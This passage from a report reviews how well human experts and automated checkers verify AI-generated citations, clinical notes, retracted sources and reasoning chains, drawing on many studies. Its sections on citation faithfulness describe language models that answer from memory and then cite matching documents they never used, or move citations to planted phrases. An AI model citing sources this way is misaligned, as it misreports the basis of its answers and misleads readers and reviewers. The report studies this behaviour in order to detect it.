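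The difference varied between systems. One system's score rose from 0.49 to 0.80, overtaking another's, which rose from 0.61 to 0.70, so a developer couldn't correct the model's scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

Upadhyay and colleagues still found that the two overall rankings were similar. They do not report how often the labels matched on individual sentences, and they did not have anyone re-judge the disagreements. The model may have been too lenient, or the assessors may again have missed support that was in the passage.

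### Checkers that read snippets and checkers that read documents

At TREC, GPT-4o was given the passage it had to judge, but the checkers in the DeepFact study had to find the evidence themselves because they were judging whether the published literature supported a claim. Huang and colleagues scored these checkers on 621 claims from 15 deep research reports, including the planted errors, against the labels the doctoral students had reached after the last round of disputes. They merged the labels "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported".

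In the table, precision is the share of claims passed by the checker that are supported according to the reference labels. Recall is the share of supported claims that the checker passed. Both describe the checker, whereas citation precision and recall describe the answer being checked. The last column is an approximation calculated from the other three.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsupported claims rejected |
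|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 77% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 61% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 76% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 80% |

SAFE, a fact-checking tool from 2024, splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each, and judges them from the snippets in the search results. It rejected about 80% of the unsupported claims, as many as the best checker in the table, but it also rejected 59% of the supported ones. Accepting every claim would have been about 61% accurate, better than SAFE's 55.9%.

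Snippets are a poor source for checking claims from a research report, because the evidence is often spread over a whole paper. Automated checkers that rely on them tend to label a claim "unsupported" when the search finds no matching sentence. The scoring rule makes this worse, because a sentence fails if any one of its facts fails. If a checker recognises 80% of supported facts and its misses are independent, it will pass only 41% of fully supported sentences that contain four facts.

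GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, passed nearly every supported claim but also about 78% of the unsupported ones. It passed the unsupported claims because it treated a source on the same topic as enough support. Searching more deeply did not improve its accuracy.

DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, first reads the report for the claim's context. It then searches for documents, summarises them, and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries leave out. For example, if a summary states that a drug reduced strokes, a follow-up question could be "In which patients?" Such questions can let a checker catch a dropped qualifier without rejecting everything it doesn't find in a snippet.

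The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval because its challenges in the last two rounds led the students to change some of their labels, and Huang and colleagues then scored it against the revised labels. The planted claims are a fairer test because the researchers set the correct verdicts in advance. None of the other checkers beat DeepFact-Eval on those either, so the revisions probably don't explain its whole lead.

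### Re-checking older datasets

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and had people re-examine the cases where it disagreed with the existing labels.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | Agreement with the labels | Estimated accuracy after the re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
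| *ExpertQA* | 200 | 90 | 55.0% | not given |

SciFact is a dataset of scientific claims labelled on the basis of paper abstracts. In 12 of the 29 disputes, the abstract did not justify the dataset's label. One claim, that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, was labelled as supported. The study had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but women with one rare mutation had about twice the odds of breast cancer, although that estimate was uncertain. The claim left out the word "common", and the original annotators apparently missed the omission.

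For the other 17 disputes, experts compared the evidence for both labels without knowing which label came from the checker. They sided with the checker in four cases and the dataset in six, and couldn't decide the other seven.

The 94.7% depends on how we count these cases. Huang and colleagues credited the checker with all 12 disputes where the abstract did not justify the label, and with 40% of the other 17. But a label that the abstract doesn't justify may still be correct. The checker's accuracy is 86.7% if we credit it only with the four disputes that the experts decided in its favour, and 96.8% if we count only the six decisions against it as errors.

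SciFact's annotators and DeepFact-Eval also answered slightly different questions, because the annotators compared a claim with one abstract while DeepFact-Eval searched the wider literature. DeepFact-Eval rejected the dataset's label for one claim about the safety of ADHD medication because newer studies had found a risk. The label could still be right about what the abstract supports.

Factcheck-Bench contains claims from language models' answers to general questions. One claim it labels as true is that the US Supreme Court's decision in *NYSRPA v. Bruen* was seen as a setback for supporters of gun rights. But the court struck down a restriction on carrying guns, and many people saw the decision as a victory for those supporters. Other disputes had no clear answer, such as whether China's Olympic success has been "remarkable".

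The re-check of this dataset is weaker evidence than the one for SciFact, because the researchers did it themselves. They attribute 32 of the 36 disputes to problems with the labels. Counting all 32 in the checker's favour would give an accuracy of 98%, not 93.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The *ExpertQA* result is the most striking because those labels came from people with experience in the relevant field. Huang and colleagues drew 100 claims that the original experts had labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect". Of the 90 disputes between the checker and the original experts, they set aside 14 that concerned advice or remarks that can't be true or false. New experts re-labelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing either earlier verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28.

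In one case, the original expert accepted the statement that an in-memory database resides "entirely" in memory and "does not persist data on disk". Many such databases can save data to disk, so the statement is too absolute. An expert may overlook this error because the general idea is right.

These 28 cases do not mean that nearly half of *ExpertQA* is mislabelled. The researchers drew half of their sample from claims labelled "definitely incorrect", which is a rare label, and rare labels tend to contain a larger share of mistakes. For example, if 3% of claims are wrong, and experts reject all of those plus 2% of the sound ones, about two in five rejections will be mistakes. Including so many of these claims would have greatly increased the number of disputes.

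The new experts also had the advantage of being able to use search engines and language models, whereas the original experts were advised to spend two or three minutes on each claim. A language model could have helped the new experts find the right answer, but it could also have led them to make the same mistakes as the checker.

All three re-checks covered only the disputed claims, so they could turn an apparent checker error into a success, but never the reverse. Claims that the checker and the dataset both got wrong still count as correct answers by the checker. The new estimates show that many of the old labels were unreliable, but they may overstate the checker's accuracy.

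### Clinicians and software

Agreement between automated checkers and experts has varied widely across medical studies. VeriFact, the tool that checks hospital summaries against patient records, matched the clinicians' final labels on up to 92.7% of statements. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as judges in healthcare, reports that this figure is for whole sentences and that agreement on short claims was 88.8%.

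This weakens the case that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician. The earlier estimate suggests that a clinician outside the majority vote would match the majority on about 93% of short claims, so VeriFact may do somewhat worse. The comparison is still imperfect because the 88.8% may include summaries written by doctors, on which the clinicians agreed less often.

Genovese and colleagues also note that VeriFact often rejected statements in those summaries because the doctors had drawn on information that wasn't in the record. Such a statement can be true of the patient even though the record doesn't support it. Other rejections probably came from failed searches, since VeriFact performed better when it retrieved more facts for each claim.

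Another study in the review found that a GPT-4o judge caught errors a clinician had missed, such as drugs for other conditions listed in an answer about asthma. Reviewers may easily overlook one wrong item in a plausible list. In a separate experiment, five models judged 35 answers that sounded plausible but contradicted medical consensus. They flagged almost all of them, and the one failure involved a subtle error about how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads.

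*Human-AI Agreement in Citation Validation of an AI-Generated Subspecialty Anesthesiology Knowledge Base* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. An AI and a human validator each gave a verdict of "pass", "conditional" or "fail" on 570 citations from OpenEvidence, an AI search service for physicians. When "conditional" was counted as a pass, the two agreed on 85.8% of the citations, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.06.

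By our calculation from the published figures, the validators failed 74 citations, the AI failed 17, and both failed only five. Almost all of their agreement was on citations that neither failed. When Li and colleagues also counted the AI's "conditional" verdicts as warnings, the AI flagged 46 of the 74. But it then flagged 48% of all the citations, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 36 of the 74.

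The AI's rejections were not very stable either. It later reassessed 112 of the citations, including all 17 it had failed, and failed only 12 of those 17 again. The human verdicts may not have been reliable, since only one validator checked each citation. Validators judged relevance and translation quality as well as scientific accuracy, so some of the disagreements were not about whether the source supported the claim.

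Agreement was far higher in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* by Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026). Physicians at the Mayo Clinic reviewed 1,285 answers that an AI assistant had given to patients before or after surgery, and a language model judged the same answers. The model and the physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct in 93.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.84. The model rejected 322 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered incorrect.

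The judge had several advantages in this study. It received approved medical guidance with each answer, and Collaco and colleagues had refined its instructions by comparing its verdicts with physicians' labels on 132 practice questions. About 28% of the answers were incorrect, so it had many more faults to find than the AI in the anesthesiology study. It judged whole answers, not citations, so the figures don't show how well it would detect an unsupported claim.

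### Too lenient or too strict

Automated checkers err in different directions across these studies. The table's percentages are shares of all items in each comparison, and "more lenient" means the checker's verdict was more favourable than the human or reference label. The first row uses all three support labels, and the others use two.

| Checker and comparison | Checker more lenient | Checker stricter |
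|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and TREC assessors working unaided | 30.8% | 13.2% |
| The Allen Institute's judge and AI researchers | 26% | 5% |
| AI reviewer and validators of anesthesiology citations | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| Mayo Clinic's judge and physicians | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-Researcher and DeepFact's labels | 30% | 1% |
| SAFE and DeepFact's labels | 8% | 36% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 and DeepFact's labels | 8% | 5% |

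A checker's procedure seems to matter more than its choice of model. SAFE and GPT-Researcher both used GPT-4.1 and judged the same claims, yet one was far too strict and the other far too lenient. A checker that has to find its own evidence will be too strict if it counts a claim as unsupported when its search fails, and too lenient if it accepts any source on the right topic.

When the model received the source text directly, as at TREC and in the Allen Institute's study, it was usually more lenient than the human assessors. This was partly because GPT-4o gave credit for a shared theme and overlooked details at the end of sentences, and partly because the TREC assessors missed statements that were in the passage.

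None of the studies reports separate miss rates for wrong numbers, wrong names, dropped qualifiers and contradictions, so any ranking of these faults must rely on examples. The examples suggest that people are more likely than models to miss support buried in a long passage, or to pass a claim because they already believe it. Models seem more likely to confuse related terms, or to accept a sentence when only part of it has support. Both miss qualifiers, as GPT-Researcher did when it accepted loosely related sources and the original annotators did with CHEK2.

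Reviewers can catch more faults if they check the pairs a model labels "partial" as well as those it labels "none". At TREC, GPT-4o answered "none" for only 39% of the pairs in which the unaided assessors saw no support, but "partial" or "none" for 83% of them. A reviewer who checked every pair with either label would have had to read 54% of all the pairs.

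## Errors that lie outside the claim and its cited page

Reviewers can't find some errors in a cited answer by comparing the claim with the page it cites, however carefully they do it. The answer may leave out a serious side effect, rely on a retracted trial, make a claim without a citation, or cite a page that the model never used. The remedy depends on why the check fails. A reviewer who doesn't know the field well enough may need a specialist's help. If the protocol doesn't have reviewers ask the right question, it needs another step. If neither the answer nor its sources contain the necessary information, someone has to get it from elsewhere.

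### Omissions

To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the source and look for its content in the answer. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two of the study's 50 doctors reviewed each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

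| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

There were nine times as many omissions, but the omission rate is only just over twice as high because the two rates have different denominators. Omissions made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%), and even a careful reviewer would have missed those omissions if she had checked only the note's sentences against the transcript.

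The 3.45% also understates how much useful information the notes lost, because the denominator includes greetings and other sentences that don't belong in a note. If only a quarter of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the model omitted about 14% of those.

Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a note written by a doctor contains, on average, at least one error and four omissions. The model made fewer errors than that and about as many omissions, although the studies may have counted them differently.

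The low hallucination rate may not carry over to other systems. The 450 notes came from 18 versions of the prompt and software, apparently run on the same 25 consultations, since 49,590 is 18 times 2,755. The preprint by Asgari and colleagues also lists all its authors as working at Tortus AI, and the study tested the team's own note-writing system. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, which puts this study at the bottom of the range. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, hallucinations averaged 33.6% and omissions 38.5% when a single model gave the recommendation, both far higher than in this study.

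Listing what the note must contain seems to reduce omissions. One revised prompt told the model to record whether the patient had drug allergies, include important negative findings and keep any quantities. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, although the prompt changed in other ways too. A reviewer could use a similar list. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, points out that omitting a contraindication, a reason not to give a patient a drug, may be as harmful as inventing a fact. A reviewer of drug advice could therefore always check whether the source reports a contraindication that the answer leaves out.

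Knowing where errors tend to occur also helps checkers find them. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 55% of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which examined summaries of 100 emergency visits, suggests that omissions and hallucinations may tend to occur in different parts of a summary.

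For consultation notes, the limit comes from the protocol. A transcript averaged about 110 sentences, so a reviewer can read all of it if asked. In the invented velatran example, she could find the doubled risk of serious bleeding by reading the rest of Okafor's abstract. A deep research report is harder to check because the relevant source is the whole literature. A reviewer who read every cited paper in full would still miss an important trial that the report never cited, unless she already knew about it or searched for it.

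### Retracted papers

A paper's text usually stays the same when a journal retracts it, so a reviewer who checks an accurate claim against the paper will still find it fully supported. The reviewer may not see a retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, notes that readers may open a copy archived before the retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the retracted paper. If a model cites the Wikipedia page, checking whether the cited source has been retracted won't reveal the problem, because the retracted paper is a source for that page and not the one the model cited.

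*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three assistants with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek may have failed to find most of the papers rather than screened them out, since ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind a question.

An LLM judge can't reliably identify retracted papers from its training alone. Thelwall gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 papers retracted before October 2023. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, to maximise the chance that the training data covered their retractions. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of them as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. A panel of all three would have done little better, since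 all three missed the same 125 papers.

The models often justified the answer "not retracted" by noting that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may not have drawn on what they had learned in training. They rarely claimed a retraction falsely, doing so only 28 times when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 papers that had not been retracted. But when they did claim a retraction, the details they gave were usually wrong, and in some cases they invented a whole retraction notice for a sound paper.

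The models also failed to identify which papers deserved retraction. Thelwall asked them whether the full texts contained clear errors in research methods, and for every journal they answered "yes" for more than half of the papers on which they gave a verdict. Gemma 3 did so for at least 97% in each journal, so its answers couldn't distinguish unreliable papers from ordinary ones.

This is mainly a limit of the protocol and is simple to fix. Software can look up each cited paper in a database of retractions without an expert. If a paper has been retracted, someone then has to decide what that means for the claim. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* therefore holds AI tools to a strict standard, requiring them to explain the retraction as well as recognise it. If a journal withdrew Okafor's paper because the same results had appeared elsewhere, the stroke figures might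 still be right, but if the reason was fabricated data, they would be worthless.

A lookup also misses papers that are in doubt but still officially valid. Thelwall's sample came from a list of retracted or otherwise concerning articles kept by Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions. Of the 217 high-profile articles with abstracts, 44 had not been retracted, so a check for retraction alone would have passed all 44.

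### Evidence on the other side

An answer can cite a sound source and still mislead if it ignores other studies. Suppose Okafor's trial is good but four later trials found no benefit from velatran. A reviewer who has only the claim and Okafor's paper has no reason to suspect this. Huang and colleagues point out that citation checks treat support from one text as if it were support from the scientific consensus.

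The 2025 BioGen track, a biomedical part of the TREC evaluations, had a separate task for finding opposing evidence. Each system received a medical question, one sentence from an answer, and the PubMed identifiers of papers already cited for that sentence. The system had to return up to three further papers that supported the sentence and up to three that contradicted it. If it found both kinds, the contradicting papers took priority.

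Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe their GE HealthCare team's approach to the task in *Negation is Not Semantic*. Many search systems convert texts into numbers that represent their meaning, then look for texts with similar numbers. This works poorly for finding contradictions, because "velatran prevents strokes" and "there is no evidence that velatran prevents strokes" are about the same subject and get very similar numbers.

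The team had no correct answers for BioGen while developing its method, so it used SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims described earlier. It scored each system by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. A system that always puts a correct paper first scores 1, and one whose first correct paper is always fourth scores 0.25. For contradictions, the team's complex meaning-based searches scored 0.023, while a simpler keyword method scored 0.750.

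That method first finds 1,000 papers by keyword. It keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negating phrases, such as "no evidence of" or "absence of", then uses a language model to identify those that contradict the claim. In the official evaluation, the team came second in finding contradictions.

The filter discards sentences that contradict the claim without using a negating phrase, such as a report that strokes were 20% more common on velatran. The method is therefore better at finding studies that failed to confirm a result than studies that found the reverse.

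Even after a perfect search, a cardiologist would have to judge whether the contradicting trials used the same dose in similar patients, which trials were large and well run, and whether the older results still apply. A reviewer without this knowledge could read all five papers and still not know whether the claim was fair. To catch one-sided evidence, the protocol has to require a search, but how useful the search is depends on the reviewer's knowledge.

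### Claims without a citation

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, so a claim without a citation can't lower it. The invented answer about velatran earlier in this report had four claims and five citations, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. If the model had kept only the citation to Okafor, precision would have risen to 100%, but only one claim would have had support instead of two, and recall would have fallen to 25%. A model can therefore score higher by citing less when a study samples citations and reports only precision.

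The uncited claims may also be among the most important. Huang and colleagues note that such claims in deep research reports often combine findings from several documents. For example, a report might cite a source for each trial result but none for its conclusion about which drug to use.

Liu and colleagues count every uncited claim as unsupported, which records the missing citation but doesn't settle whether the claim is true. To settle that, a reviewer has to judge the claim against the wider literature, as the DeepFact students did, and find the evidence herself. The protocol determines whether reviewers notice the claim, and once they do, the difficulty is that they lack the information to judge it.

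Developers can also require the model to give a citation for every sentence. BioGen's other task did this for answers of up to 250 words. When Sahoo and colleagues added one example answer to their prompt, the share of sentences with citations rose from 50% to 100% in their own tests. In the official evaluation the share was 98.77%, and none of the citations contradicted its sentence. Those two figures don't show whether the answers left out opposing papers or whether the model used the papers it cited. A model that has to cite something can write the sentence from memory and look for a matching paper afterwards.

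### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In their example, a user asks a model for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document contains the answer, Berlin, but the model also learned it in training. The model could take the answer from the document, or it could answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so an expert who rates the claim as fully supported is right either way.

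If a reader only wants to know whether a claim has support, it hardly matters whether the model took it from the cited page or from memory. It matters more if she uses the system repeatedly. A model that answers from memory may keep recommending an old dose after it has retrieved a new guideline. If it looks for a matching page only after answering, it may also pass over pages that disagree.

### Planting a phrase in another document

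To detect citations that a model attaches afterwards, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They had it answer questions with citations, then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words.

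The model did so in 12% of cases when the phrase was in an unrelated document, 57% when it was in a document the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was in a document the model had cited for something else. The "up to 57%" of citations reported in the paper's summary is the highest rate among conditions designed to provoke the behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

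In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run that lacked the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

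When they planted the phrase in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved there for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the phrase, the citation never moved there, so the lack of this comparison in the original study can't explain why its figure of 57% was so much higher. The studies used different models, and Wallat and colleagues apparently counted only answers in which the old phrase reappeared. Command R+ also writes an answer without citations before the cited version, which may make it more likely to attach sources afterwards.

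Search agents that give better answers don't seem to cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the test. Once the phrase is in the passage, a model that cites the passage may only be following the instruction to cite text that contains its words. The model may also have learned the answer from the article about Ledger and chosen the citation separately. According to Abbas and colleagues, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found something similar inside one small model, where a shallow process chose citations in parallel with the writing of the answer. The planted phrase shows that the choice of citation is unreliable, but not that the answer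 came from memory.

### Changing the fact in every document

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where the answer came from. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false number had used the passages, and one that gave the original number had answered from memory.

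For example, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and one model gave that year. But when the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of those passages as support.

On the main set of questions, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory, depending on which of six open models wrote them. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to leading commercial systems.

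The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects a date 150 years off may have read the passage and sensibly disbelieved it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, so the smaller changes are the better guide.

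The rate also varied with the prompt. For the same model, it rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite more readily, including when it answers from memory. A high share of cited sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that the model used the sources.

### Why reading the answer is not enough

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the claims that came from memory by using four language models trained to judge whether one text supports another. The average score was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that checks of this kind can't detect such claims, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

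The conclusion is right, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. The researchers had changed the passages, so a claim made from memory no longer agreed with the page it cited. Anyone who compared the two years could have seen the mismatch, but the four checkers missed it. The Berlin example supports the conclusion better. When the documents are unaltered, the faithful and unfaithful answers have the same words and cite the same page, so any reviewer or checker that sees only those has to give both the same verdict.

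People did better than the checkers when shown the altered passages. Three graduate students judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority verdict matched the test's label for 82.8% of the items that had one. In most of the disagreements, the answer repeated the false date with a comment that it looked wrong, and the students took the comment as a sign that the answer came from memory. They would have had no false date to notice in the original passages.

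Access to the model's internal probabilities helps somewhat. Abbas and colleagues compared a model's confidence in a number with and without the passages, which separated the two kinds of claim with an average score of 0.79. But the comparison mostly detects whether the model could already produce the number without the passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do so for 220 of the original numbers, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those claims. The method was not accurate enough for any of the six models to make flagging individual claims worthwhile, unless a missed claim counts as more harmful than a false alarm.

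A more experienced physician or a longer protocol wouldn't help detect unfaithful citations, because the answer and its sources don't show whether the system used those sources or answered from memory. A developer can estimate how often the system answers from memory by changing the retrieved passages and running it again. Outside reviewers of a commercial product usually can't, because they don't control what the system retrieves.

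## Checking reasoning chains and proofs

Models often explain an answer in a series of steps, known as a reasoning chain. Some steps state facts, which a reviewer can check against a source like any other claim. Others are inferences, which have to follow from the steps before them. Errors also spread, because later steps build on earlier ones.

### A chain with one wrong step

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients over 65 with atrial fibrillation, all on warfarin. It will switch them to velatran, the invented drug from earlier sections, if that would prevent at least five strokes in two years. It asks a model whether to switch and gets this chain:

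| Step | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In Okafor's trial, 5% of patients on warfarin had a stroke within two years. | fact | supported |
| 2. In the same trial, 4% of patients on velatran had one. | fact | supported |
| 3. Velatran therefore lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. | inference | invalid |
| 4. Switching 1,000 patients would therefore prevent 200 strokes. | inference | follows from step 3, but false |
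| 5. That is more than five, so the clinic should switch. | inference | right answer, wrong reason |

The model has confused a relative reduction of 20% with an absolute one. The real difference is one percentage point, so switching would prevent about 10 strokes. That is still more than the five the clinic requires, so the answer is right, and a reviewer who marked only the answer would miss the mistake. If the clinic had required 50 prevented strokes, the same mistake would have led to the wrong answer. A reviewer who checked only the citations would also miss the mistake, because Okafor's paper supports both steps that cite it.

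Steps 4 and 5 are hard to label. Step 4 contains no new mistake, since 20 per cent of 1,000 is 200, but it is false because it relies on an earlier error. A protocol therefore needs a rule for labelling steps that come after an error.

### Labelling every step

The most thorough procedure is to label every step of a reasoning chain. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) did this for the REVEAL dataset in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The dataset contains chains that three language models wrote to answer questions about general knowledge, sport and rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

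The annotators first marked whether each step stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then judged facts and inferences as separate tasks, because concentrating on one can interfere with the other. For inferences, they assumed that every stated fact was true. If a chain contains a wrong population figure for Texas that is higher than California's, the inference that Texas has more people is still valid. For facts, they compared the step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. They marked inferences that came after an invalid one as "undefined", so steps 4 and 5 of the velatran chain would get that label.

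Five annotators labelled each chain, drawn from a pool of 13 who were not domain experts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, well below what Xu and colleagues' annotators reached when they rated citations. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the chains because at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Of the disputed inferences in those chains, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, and 29% came after an invalid inference. Annotators evidently found it hard to judge steps that follow an error, even though they had a rule for doing so.

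About 77% of the remaining chains had at least one factual step without full support, while only 18.5% had an invalid inference. But when the team examined 40 of the unsupported steps, they found that 21 were correct. In 13 of those cases, the Wikipedia paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga.

The automated checkers were worse at checking logic than facts. Their F1 scores penalise both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect checker scores 100. The best checker scored 88 at telling supported facts from unsupported ones, but none scored above 78 at telling valid inferences from invalid ones. The language models among them labelled most inferences valid.

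The models judged whole chains better when they first gave a verdict on each step. Google's PaLM 2 scored 62 when it judged a chain all at once and 76 when its verdicts on the separate steps were combined. These models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how current checkers perform, but repeating the comparison on a newer judge would cost little.

### Finding the first wrong step

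A reviewer can stop at the first error and leave the later steps unlabelled. For the velatran chain, she would answer "step 3". In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this procedure on 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote for mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad questions.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They still struggled with the competition problems, and hesitated over a step when they weren't sure how to solve the problem. The team therefore gave them reference solutions, but told them to verify the model's steps one by one.

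Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three all agreed. The last column shows what share of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

| Problem set | Agreement on faulty solutions | Agreement on sound solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
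|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement fell as the problems got harder, and it was always much lower on faulty solutions than on sound ones. The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study showed the same pattern when they checked hospital summaries.

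The figures in the table are also too favourable, because they leave out solutions on which no three of the five annotators agreed. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly all for this reason. If we count those as disagreements, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of all solutions.

Some of these disagreements are milder than they look. Two people can both see that a solution is wrong but differ about where it goes wrong. To count as agreeing, annotators had to name the same step, and faulty solutions to the Olympiad problems had nearly nine steps on average. In the velatran chain, one reviewer might choose step 3 and another step 4, where the number of strokes becomes absurd.

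The last column shows that a right answer can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. On the hardest set, more than half of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. Current models may do much better, but the trend suggests that checking only final answers is riskiest on the hardest problems, where reviewers would most want to avoid checking every step.

ProcessBench is still used to test automated checkers, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). A checker's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approved everything would score zero.

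### Comparing with an expert's chain

An expert can also decide in advance which steps a good answer needs, then count how many the model's chain contains. For the clinic's question, an expert might list four: the risk on warfarin, the risk on velatran, the difference of one percentage point, and the 10 strokes prevented. The model's chain has the first two, so it would score 2/4, or 0.5.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the 500 difficult medical questions in the MedThink-Bench set. Two physicians wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models then answered the questions. Medical experts scored the models' reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini also scored it by checking whether it included each of the physicians' steps.

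The correlation between the experts' scores and GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the reasoning chains. GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents, while the experts took about 62 hours. These figures exclude the time physicians spent writing the reference steps, so the saving is largest when many models answer the same questions. A hospital checking one new answer would have no reference steps to use.

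GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the experts depended mostly on having the physicians' steps. Without them, its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27) and were much more lenient. It gave every model an average between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

It is less clear how independent the experts' scores were. Zhou and colleagues write in one passage that the experts decided for themselves how many steps each question required, but in another that they checked which of the annotated steps were present. If the experts used the same list of steps as GPT-4o-mini, some of the correlation comes from that.

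The method also measures how complete an explanation is more than whether it is free of errors. A chain that contains all the necessary steps and one dangerous false one still gets full marks. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly (69%), but MedGemma-27B, a small Google model that answered only 38% correctly, got the highest reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a wrong answer through partly valid reasoning or a right answer through flawed reasoning. Another possible explanation is that o3 wrote shorter explanations and lost marks for steps it left out.

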